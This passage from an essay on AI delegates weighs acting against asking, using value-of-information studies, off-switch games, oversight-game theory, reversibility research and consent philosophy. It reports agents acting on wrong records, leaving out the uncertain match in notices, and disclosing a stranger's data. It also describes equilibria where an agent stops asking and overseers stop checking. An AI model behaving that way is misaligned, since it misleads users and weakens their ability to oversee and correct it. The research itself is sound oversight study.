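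- In online shopping, the researchers removed details from product requests, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt". GPT-4o scored the agent's purchase from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the intended product.

The agent lost a fixed number of points, usually 0.01 or 0.05, for each question it asked. The rival methods were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence in its best answer reached a cutoff.

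The researchers combined the animal and medical tasks into one score. The published totals correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20 points. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask when it feels unsure | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
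| Confidence cutoff of 0.90 | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ten questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Twenty questions (ten for diagnoses) | 87% | 78% | 20 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information, told 0.01 | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 14.14 | 9.10 |
| Value of information, told 0.05 | 74% | 78% | 11.5 | 13.97 | 9.07 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that, at a cost of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Separate cutoffs for animals and diagnoses would not have closed this gap, because 0.90 was the best of the three cutoffs in the table for both. But 0.90 was also the highest, and the score rose with each increase, so a stricter cutoff might have done better. At the same cost, always asking 20 questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the value-of-information agent. At 0.05, where the cost is high enough for the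 choice to matter, the value-of-information agent outscored every other method.

The flight task is the closest of the four to a personal delegate's work, because the agent has to predict one person's choice from a short history. Without asking questions, GPT-4.1 got an average reward of 0.17. The value-of-information agent got 0.36 with about 1.5 questions per user, while an agent with a fixed budget needed four questions to get the same reward. An agent using the best confidence threshold got 0.24 with 2.8 questions. So the benefit came mostly from choosing better questions, though the extra steps of generating and scoring candidates may account for some of it.

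Dong and colleagues say that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. They do not list the 20 conditions, and their tables show a rival scoring higher in at least five comparisons. Three of those margins are small, and the other two comparisons come from a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined game at five prices.

| Price per question | Best rival | Its score | Value of information |
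|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence cutoff of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence cutoff of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence cutoff of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The largest gain was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05 per question. The size of this gain is uncertain, because the appendix gives different scores for the same model, game and cost, with 4.05 for value of information and 3.79 for the best rival. The loss at a cost of 0.20 is more informative, because there the agent did worse than one that never asks. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, so on average it cannot do worse than that. This agent must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions. On flights, GPT-4.1 underestimated how much its questions would help. With a true cost of 0.05 per question,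 it scored 0.25 when told that cost. When told the cost was 0.01, it asked more questions and scored 0.28.

Two examples show how the rule is meant to work. In a guessing game with a cost of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, while the 0.90 threshold agent took 17 to reach the same answer. In a diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, and was wrong. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it behaves this way.

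The tests used simulated users, a fixed list of possible actions, and the same penalty for the tenth question as for the first. Real users misunderstand questions, give answers that are not on the list, and lose patience.

### Letting the user decide

The same inequality appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to its user, where *U* may be negative and doing nothing is worth 0. The user knows *U*, but the robot is unsure of it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the user decides whether to allow it.

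A rational user allows the action only when *U* is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's belief about *U*. This is the value of information for the question "Shall I do this?", with no charge for asking. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

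Suppose that booking the 11:00 saves the user 20 minutes if it is the train she wants and wastes 40 if it isn't, compared with leaving her to book. At 80% confidence, the booking is worth 8 minutes on average (0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 40). If the delegate waits for her decision, she allows the booking only when it is right, which is worth 16 minutes on average (0.80 × 20), or 8 more than going ahead.

This advantage shrinks as the user makes more mistakes. If she makes the right decision 90% of the time, whichever train is right, waiting is worth 13.6 minutes and the advantage falls to 5.6 minutes. If she is right less than two-thirds of the time, the delegate does better by going ahead. If deciding also takes her 3 minutes, that threshold rises to about 79%.

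Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the user is to allow an action as it gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the user's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides came at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch for reasons unrelated to how well it drives, so the car shouldn't offer one.

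A designer could make a delegate ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it becomes inefficient.

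*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the user knows everything relevant about the action. In its example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has some code and knows only which version it works on. All four combinations of the user's version and the code's version are equally likely.

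| | Code works on 1.0 only | Code works on 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval without telling her what kind of code it has, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that wants what its user wants can still have a reason not to ask, because it knows something she doesn't. The average is higher still, at 2, if the assistant tells her which version the code works on, since she can then approve it exactly when it is compatible. Similarly, a delegate's approval request for the 11:00 is more useful if it includes the fare conditions and the arrival time.

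### When the user might not check

Value-of-information formulas assume that the user attends to each question. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat the user's attention as a choice. At each step, the agent decides whether to act or ask, and the user simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or check.

| | User trusts | User checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
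| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The user can allow, replace or stop it |

The user is therefore protected only when the agent asks and she checks. In the main version of the game, the agent and the user lose the same amount when an unsafe action goes ahead, and both lose a small amount each time the agent asks or the user checks. In one test, the loss was 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for checking. If a check always prevents the harm, the agent should ask and the user should check whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4% (0.2/50), which is the value-of-information rule again.

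Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent and user have any safe joint policy, they have one that uses the least possible asking and checking, and neither can reduce that amount alone without making the policy unsafe. They also prove that whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the user does not lose, provided that the two are in a potential game (where one shared function tracks what each gains by changing strategy) and the user gets no separate benefit from being asked.

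The payoffs also allow a bad outcome, in which the agent never asks and the user never checks. If the user never checks, asking only lowers the agent's payoff, so the agent does best by never asking. If the agent never asks, the user gains nothing by checking. Neither can do better by changing alone, however dangerous the actions are. The theorem shows that a safe arrangement exists, but a delegate and its user could still settle into this bad one.

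Researchers built 144 scenarios from a benchmark for tool-using assistants. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on Binance without saying what to buy or how much. The researchers trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, and tested the pair on 30 scenarios held out of training. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human checked at 99.8% and 2.7%. But no person took part, and the researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky and built the penalties into the training. The agent learned to recognise hazardous steps in such scenarios, which is different from estimating how unsure it is about one user's wishes.

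### How people choose between acting and asking

If people weigh a question's value against its cost themselves, users may find it natural for a delegate to do the same. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. It measured expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. This equals the value of a perfect answer.

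In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending bar when a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one category, or ask what the customer was after. People asked more often when the list was long and they didn't know the customer's taste than when they could guess it. When the list was short, they tended to recite it in full. A model based on expected regret fitted these choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of a long answer.

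The second experiment, with 120 people, is closer to delegation because it tested requests for action. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask and how likely they were to act.

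Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from a little to a lot changed it by only 0.03. People seemed to consider asking as soon as there was any doubt. Their willingness to act directly, by contrast, kept falling as uncertainty grew. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking modestly, by about 4.5 points, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 8.5.

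These results partly support the value-of-information view. People responded to uncertainty and stakes in the predicted directions, but they were no more inclined to ask with three cabinets than with two, even though a blind guess is wrong more often with three. The fitted model covers only the first experiment, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the burden of asking, which is half of the trade-off. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by asking.

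### One model supplies every number

In Dong and colleagues' method, the same language model estimates the user's wishes, generates the questions and simulates her answers. Suppose it estimates a 98% chance that she wants the 11:00, when the true chance is 80%. When rebooking is hard, asking appears to save only 1.2 minutes (0.02 × 60), less than the 3 minutes it takes, so the delegate books without asking. The true expected loss from booking is 12 minutes (0.20 × 60). Simulating her answers doesn't expose the mistake, because a model that is wrong about her preference will also simulate the wrong answer.

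A wish that is missing from the list causes similar trouble. If the meeting has moved online and she no longer needs a train, a delegate that considers only the 07:00 and 11:00 trains assigns no value to a question that would reveal this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model generate new readings of the request as the conversation goes on, but this helps only after she has said something surprising.

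The threshold view shares the first weakness, since it needs the same probability. Calculating the value of information lets a delegate compare questions, but the simulated answers add another source of error. Dong and colleagues found their models less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals, yet the method still did well on diagnoses when the penalty for asking was moderate. A delegate can also limit the effect of errors by drawing its inputs from different places. The user can set the stakes for broad kinds of action herself, and the delegate can check its probabilities against her answers, provided that it sometimes asks about decisions it is sure of, as the threshold view also requires.

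### Looking one question ahead

The calculation scores each question as if the delegate had to act right after the answer, which can lead the delegate to ask questions in a worse order. When rebooking is hard, the calculation ranks "Which train?" above "Will you be there all day?", with net values of 9 and 8.5 minutes. But the delegate could start with the second question, which takes half a minute, and follow up only if she says yes. The expected total, counting her time and the remaining risk, would then be about 1.8 minutes instead of 3.

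Valuing questions one at a time can also make the delegate miss useful ones. Suppose the 07:00 is right only if her client wants a morning meeting and she has to be home for dinner. The two conditions are independent and each has a 40% chance of being true, so the 07:00 has a 16% chance of being right. If she confirms one condition, the chance rises to 40%, and the 11:00 is still the better choice. Neither question would change the booking by itself, so each has a value of zero and the delegate asks neither. If rebooking is hard, it accepts an expected loss of 9.6 minutes. If each question took a minute, asking the second only when she confirmed the first condition would take 1.4 minutes on average and remove the risk.

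Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look one step ahead, because planning a whole conversation exactly is computationally intractable. A delegate can often avoid the problem by including a question about the choice itself. "Which train?" would have settled this case in 3 minutes. That works less well when the user can't yet answer, for example because she hasn't thought about dinner. The calculation also leaves out any use the answer may have in later bookings.

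### Putting a price on the user's attention

The formula subtracts a question's burden from its benefit, so both must be in the same units. Minutes work for trains, where a mistake and a question both take time, but they work badly for an email that offends a friend or a payment to the wrong person. Tsvilodub and colleagues could not extend their own model directly to the sledgehammer scenarios for this reason. An overlong answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and they see no obvious common unit for the two. Dong and colleagues assumed the point penalties for questions in their tests, and nobody measured whether a question is worth 0.01 or 0.05 of a correct animal to a real person.

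The delegate often doesn't need to know a question's exact cost, though. It should ask about the hard-to-rebook train if asking costs less than 12 minutes, and it should book the easy one without asking if "Which train?" is the only available question and costs more than 2 minutes. A rough estimate is enough unless a question's value and cost are close, and then a wrong decision wastes little. Dong and colleagues' results partly support this. In the animal and medical game, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 when told the real cost of a question, 0.01, and 13.97 when told it was five times higher. The same error did more harm on flights, where it cut the score from 0.35 to 0.29 because the agent stopped asking questions that would have improved its predictions.

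## The case for acting in ways the user can undo

The threshold and value-of-information rules both treat an action as final when they compare it with asking. But a delegate can often act and still leave the final decision to the user. It can fill in the booking form and let her press the button, buy a ticket she can return, or book the 11:00 and tell her while she can still change it. On the reversibility view, the delegate should look for such an action before it interrupts her, because a mistake she can undo usually does her much less harm.

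According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent may act on an assumption if it has seen that the assumption holds, if the user has confirmed it, or if it tells the user about the assumption while she can still undo the action. Suppose the user asks it to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and its search reports two matching reservations but shows only one. The agent can open the second reservation or ask which one the user means. If the user can reverse a cancellation, the agent can also cancel the first and tell her about the second. It has to tell her, because otherwise she wouldn't know she had a reason to undo the cancellation.

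### Five ways to leave her the last word

The most cautious option is a draft. The delegate fills in the form, stops before payment, and shows her the train, the fare and the arrival time. For a longer plan, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates the steps and shows the user what would change. A draft helps most when the work is slow to do and quick to check, such as a reply to a long email. But nothing happens until she looks at it. If the 11:00 sells out while she is in a meeting, she misses that train, just as she would if the delegate had asked a question and she hadn't answered.

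With a veto window, the delegate tells her that it will book the 11:00 in half an hour unless she objects. It can go ahead without an answer, but she has to see the message in time to object. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, notes that people could in principle step in partway through an agent's sequence of operations. In the incidents it covers, the chance to step in passed before anyone could use it.

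The delegate can also book at once and send her a notice with a way to undo the booking. This secures the seat, but she has to spot a mistake before the undo period ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a log of all the agent's actions with an undo button for each reversible one. When an action can't be undone, the interface should make that clear and offer the best substitute, such as a follow-up to an email already sent.

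A fourth option is a refundable or smaller version of the action, such as a flexible ticket, or one sample chair instead of twelve. Suppose a flexible ticket cuts the time lost to a wrong booking from 60 minutes to 10. At 80% confidence, the expected loss from booking falls from 12 minutes to 2. Since a question takes 3 minutes, the flexible ticket beats asking only if the extra fare is worth less than a minute of her time. If she is on a plane and can't answer, the flexible ticket is worth buying as long as the extra fare is worth less than 10 minutes of her time. The option fails when the refund comes as a voucher, carries a fee or expires before she notices the problem.

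Finally, the delegate can do the part it is sure of and ask about the rest. If the user needs a hotel in Leeds whichever train she takes, the delegate can book the hotel and ask only which train she wants. This works badly when the parts depend on each other. If the delegate has the wrong date, it will book the hotel for the wrong night, and a booking she can't cancel commits her to the trip before she has chosen a train.

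### How many mistakes she has to catch

Suppose that the hard-to-rebook train allows free changes for an hour after booking. The delegate books the 11:00 at 80% confidence and sends a notice that takes her half a minute to read. She catches 90% of wrong bookings within the hour, and fixing one takes her 5 minutes. A mistake she misses wastes 60 minutes. The expected loss has three parts:

- reading the notice, 0.5 minutes;
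- fixing mistakes she catches, 0.20 × 0.90 × 5 = 0.9 minutes;
- living with mistakes she misses, 0.20 × 0.10 × 60 = 1.2 minutes.

The total is 2.6 minutes, less than the 3 minutes a question takes. If she catches only half the mistakes, the total rises to 7 minutes, so the delegate should ask.

In general, let *n* be the time a notice takes, *d* the share of mistakes she catches in time, and *f* the time a fix takes. Acting with a notice beats asking when

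*n* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *L*] < *c*.

The part in square brackets is the average loss from a mistake once she receives notices. In the example it is 10.5 minutes, compared with 60 without a notice. The formula rearranges to a confidence cutoff, as before:

*p* > 1 − (*c* − *n*) / [*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *L*].

The notice therefore lowers the cutoff for this train from 95% to 76%, so a delegate that is 80% confident can act. If she catches only half the mistakes, the cutoff falls only to 92%.

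The table shows the expected loss in minutes at 80% confidence.

| | A mistake wastes 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, she catches every mistake | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Notice, she catches 90% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Notice, she catches 50% | 2.0 | 7.0 | 31.0 |
| Notice, she catches 10% | 2.4 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Book without a notice | 2.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| Ask first | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

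If she catches every mistake, the stakes don't matter. Otherwise, she needs to catch a larger share of mistakes as the stakes rise, from 86% when a mistake wastes an hour to 97% when it wastes five. So a notice is a good substitute for a question at moderate stakes, but not at high stakes unless she catches nearly every mistake.

The same formula applies to a veto window. If objecting before the booking takes her 1 minute instead of 5, the expected loss falls from 2.6 minutes to about 1.9. But if there is a 2% chance that the train sells out during the half-hour wait, and she would lose 60 minutes as a result, waiting adds 1.2 minutes to the expected loss, which makes the window worse than booking at once.

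The formula also assumes that the notice mentions what might be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 models, using tasks where the tool description said that the action was reversible and a restore tool existed. Several models that had held back from an irreversible action now went ahead. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 mentioned that match in at most half of the runs where they acted. A user who is told only "Sophia Silva's flight is cancelled" has little reason to check. The researchers did not run this test on the newest Claude and GPT models, which always opened the second record and never acted in the irreversible version.

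### Whether undo puts things back

The word "undo" covers several different outcomes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Example for a delegate | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a timetable | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private note with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Buying a ticket with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or act within a budget agreed in advance |
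| Hard to recover | Changing who can open an account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a client | Never act autonomously |

An action can be undone only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody else has seen or acted on the change. The last condition excludes many everyday actions. Moving a meeting back to its old time restores the calendar, but colleagues may already have rearranged their afternoons around the new time.

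Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that connect agents to other software. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover, 18 as compensable and 31 as restorable. Their policy would let an agent act first and notify the user afterwards only with the restorable tools, which are 15% of the 203. The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. When one of them rated 148 of the tools, again with AI help, he matched the draft label for 75 and chose a stricter class for 67. The figures don't show how often people use each tool, so the share of a delegate's daily actions that its user could undo may be very different.

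Their experiments show how an undo can itself cause harm. An agent edited a file, another person then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four variants they tried. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict. Whether an undo worked also depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

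*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, not by the command. For example, reverting a file on a laptop doesn't withdraw a version that customers have already downloaded. In the formula, *f* should cover everything needed to return the user to her original situation, and any harm that remains should count in the loss from both caught and missed mistakes.

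### Pricing a correction as well as a question

The correction formula assumes one question and a known catch rate. REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, estimates the value of questions and corrections from the conversation. It values a question much as Dong and colleagues do, by simulating answers to five candidate questions under five readings of the request and weighting each reading by how well it fits the conversation. Because a correction also tells the assistant what the user wanted, the value of acting is the value of the action now, plus the average value of acting again after a correction, minus the burden of making the correction. The assistant asks only if asking is worth more than that. The user sets a word budget for messages, and the penalty grows with every word beyond it.

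REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely reading. For the train, that is 20%, the same as the chance that the delegate is wrong. In effect, the calculation assumes that she catches every mistake, as in the first row of the table above, where the stakes don't matter.

The first test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?", which has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. A language model played a user with one reading in mind. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, while in the other the user could accept that answer or write a one-sentence correction. Another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and counts both questions and corrections as interruptions.

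| Method | Interruptions, first answer final | Interruptions, corrections allowed | Score, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary prompted agent | 3.80 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.86 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, medium word budget | 5.32 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, larger word budget | 5.18 | 3.63 | 0.569 |

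On this model, only REVOIR interrupted the user less in total when she could correct it. Its interruptions fell at six of the seven word budgets and rose slightly at the smallest. Every other method that asked questions interrupted more at every setting. The scores are close together, so the benefit is mainly fewer interruptions for about the same quality. The pattern was different with Claude Haiku 4.5, where nearly all the methods practically stopped asking once the user could correct them.

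With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly beat every method that asks questions, apparently because the model listed the actors from several versions of the film. A delegate could do something similar by reserving both trains and cancelling one, but only if cancelling were free and it were acceptable to keep a seat from another passenger in the meantime.

The second test, ADAPT, is a text simulation of cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When its prompt included example profiles of some users, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of those users' preferences and 56.0% of new users' preferences. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a method that always asked. Without the example profiles, it roughly matched that method with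 an eleventh of the questions. But users in ADAPT couldn't correct a finished action, so these results support choosing questions well, not relying on corrections.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary agents would work out the trade-off if given more time to reason. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low", and their answers did not steadily improve. The researchers suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to decide whether a question would help. Designers therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make a model ask when it should.

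REVOIR kept its advantage when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the assistant's messages with replies like "Just go with your best guess," but nobody has tested it with real users. Nine people who read logged conversations agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers. They would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, which suggests that real people may correct the assistant less often than the simulation did. A wrong booking may also do lasting damage, unlike a wrong answer about a film.

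### Whether people notice

Users often miss mistakes in finished work. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small but consequential errors when they read the usual log of the agent's steps. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident, in some cases because they had run generic checks that could not have revealed them.

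*From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports how often people caught an agent's errors, though from few sessions. Participants reviewed the agent's finished office tasks, which contained errors such as treating a fictional place on a CV as a real European one. Applying their success rates to the train example gives the following expected losses, where asking takes 3 minutes.

| How participants checked | Successful checks | Expected loss for the train |
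|---|---|---|
| Looked at the result only | 1 of 10 | 11.4 minutes |
| Also looked at the agent's workflow | 4 of 8 | 7.0 minutes |
| Compared the result with another source | 17 of 23 | 4.4 minutes |

Asking does better in every row, even without counting the extra time a thorough check takes. But participants chose their own way of checking, so the people who compared sources may simply have been more careful. A wrong departure time is also easier to spot than a town that doesn't exist. A notice like "Booked the 11:00, not the 07:00. Free changes until 15:00" points to the choice the delegate was unsure about, and a user who knows which train she wants could catch nearly every mistake.

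### An agent that deliberates for an absent user

The best evidence on how often people use an undo option comes from *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a public website where AI agents join group discussions of political and social questions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. On a schedule she sets, it joins discussions that it judges its notes cover well enough, writes an opinion in her name, and ranks the proposed consensus statements. She doesn't need to be present or know about each discussion. She can later edit or withdraw an opinion, or have the agent rewrite it, and the site immediately recalculates the consensus. A weekly email shows her the unreviewed action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent her.

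Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. This could mean that the agents represented their users well, that the users didn't look, or that they didn't care much about a discussion they had not attended. The similarity of the opinions gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. But the interview group had only 33 opinions, and similar wording doesn't prove that any one opinion was wrong.

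The few corrections show how an agent can misrepresent its user. One user changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, some added a position that the agent had left out, and another said the text was too complicated to understand. Users tried 12 times to have an agent rewrite an opinion, and 9 of those attempts ended with a saved revision. About half of the critiques came after an email prompting users to review.

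A correction also fixed less than users might expect. It usually updated the agent's notes, which changed its future opinions, but similar opinions in earlier discussions stayed as they were, and the user would have to find and revise each one. In the formula, *f* therefore grows with every action the delegate takes on the same wrong belief. If it has booked six trips on the assumption that its user likes late trains, fixing them takes her 30 minutes instead of the 5 needed for one.

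### Other people, silence and defaults

One objection is that a refund restores only the user's position. If the delegate cancels the wrong dinner reservation, the restaurant may have given away the table and the other guests may have made new plans. Zhao and colleagues simulated a shop where two customers shared a name and a zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed details from it in over 90%. The shop could undo the account changes but not the disclosures.

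Defenders of the view can reply that *L* should include everyone's losses, and that the delegate should ask before an action that affects others. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that affected people need a way to challenge an action without access to the user's agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that rollback systems can protect third parties too, for example by limiting the damage when a hijacked agent spreads malicious text to other agents. These replies narrow the view considerably, because many tasks people want to hand over, such as replying to messages and arranging meetings, involve someone else.

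Another objection is that a user's silence doesn't prove she approves, because she may not have read the notice. The ability to undo actions may make this problem worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that people who can reverse an agent's actions have less reason to monitor it, and suggests borrowing methods from insurance, such as charging users part of the price of a rollback.

The delegate can answer this objection by measuring the catch rate instead of assuming it. Suppose it makes 100 bookings and she corrects 12. It then asks her about a random 22 of the other 88 and learns that 2 were wrong, which suggests about 8 uncaught mistakes among the 88. She has caught 12 of about 20, or 60%. At that rate, booking the hard-to-rebook train with a notice has an expected loss of 5.9 minutes, so the delegate should go back to asking. The check takes her about an hour, and the estimate is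 rough because the sample contains only 2 mistakes. The check also finds only mistakes she can still recognise afterwards.

The last objection is that users tend to keep defaults. A user who would have picked the 07:00 train if asked may keep the 11:00 because it is already in her diary. If a wrong booking wastes 4 minutes and changing it takes 5, it makes sense to leave it, and the delegate records another success. Fifty such bookings would waste over three hours without one correction. The problem would be worse if the delegate's maker had a reason to prefer one railway or shop, because users would rarely object to any one purchase.

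If a user keeps a flawed booking because changing it would take 5 minutes, the flaw matters less to her than those 5 minutes. But small losses add up over many bookings, so the delegate should total them across similar bookings and occasionally ask about the whole class. A 3-minute question about whether she prefers early trains would be worthwhile, even though no single booking would justify it.

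## The case for requiring permission however good the prediction is

Under the rules described so far, a delegate asks questions to prevent mistakes, so a delegate that makes fewer mistakes has less reason to ask. On the permission view, some questions are also requests for permission. If the delegate asks "Shall I charge your card?" and the user says yes, she tells it what she wants and also gives it the right to spend her money. It did not have that right before she answered, however sure it was of what she would say.

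The argument has five steps:

1. An accurate prediction shows what the user would choose.
2. Some actions are hers to take, such as spending her money, accepting a contract or leaving her job. Anyone else may take them for her only if she has given them the power to do so.
3. She gives that power by doing something, such as saying yes, signing a form or setting a rule for future purchases.
4. Predicting that she would do this is different from her having done it.
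5. So an accurate prediction doesn't by itself entitle the delegate to take those actions, and a more accurate one doesn't either.

The argument doesn't cover reading a timetable or drafting an email, because the delegate needs no special power to do those things. People disagree most about the fourth step, since "she would have said yes" often sounds like a good excuse.

### "She would have said yes"

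Philosophers call this excuse hypothetical consent, meaning consent that a person hasn't given but would give under other conditions. The best-known criticism of it is in *The Original Position* (1973), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents or tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player never agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in. He would certainly have accepted one before the game, but this shows only that the rule is sensible.

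The reason a person would have agreed also matters. In Dworkin's variation, the player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play, and he was lucky that nobody proposed it. Similarly, suppose a delegate correctly predicts that its user would agree to work on Saturday if her manager pressed her, because she finds it hard to refuse. That prediction gives the delegate no reason to accept on her behalf before the manager has pressed her.

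Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as a normative power, a person's ability to change what others may do by making a decision. A power has its usual effect only when someone uses it, so the fact that a person would have consented does not have the usual effect of consent.

Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. Suppose a delegate predicts that its user would pick the 11:00 train because she sleeps badly and her meeting is at 2:00. Those facts are already good reasons to book the 11:00, so her predicted agreement seems to add nothing. Enoch answers that sometimes what matters is that she would agree, whatever her reasons. In those cases, the delegate doesn't need to know why she would choose the 11:00.

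Enoch thinks hypothetical consent sometimes counts. Two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion, and neither has said anything about it. One would have agreed, while the other is a Christian Scientist whose religion commits her to refusing. A doctor has some reason to treat them differently. Enoch explains this by separating two concerns behind consent. Non-alienation is the concern that a person's life should follow her own deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that some decisions are hers to make. If Enoch's daughter worries about his health and won't pass the salt when he insists on it, none of his deep commitments is at risk, but she has overruled him on something that is up to him. Hypothetical consent can address non-alienation but not sovereignty, which depends on what the person actually decides.

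On this view, a good user model helps a delegate make choices that fit what its user cares about, but it doesn't determine whether the delegate may make them.

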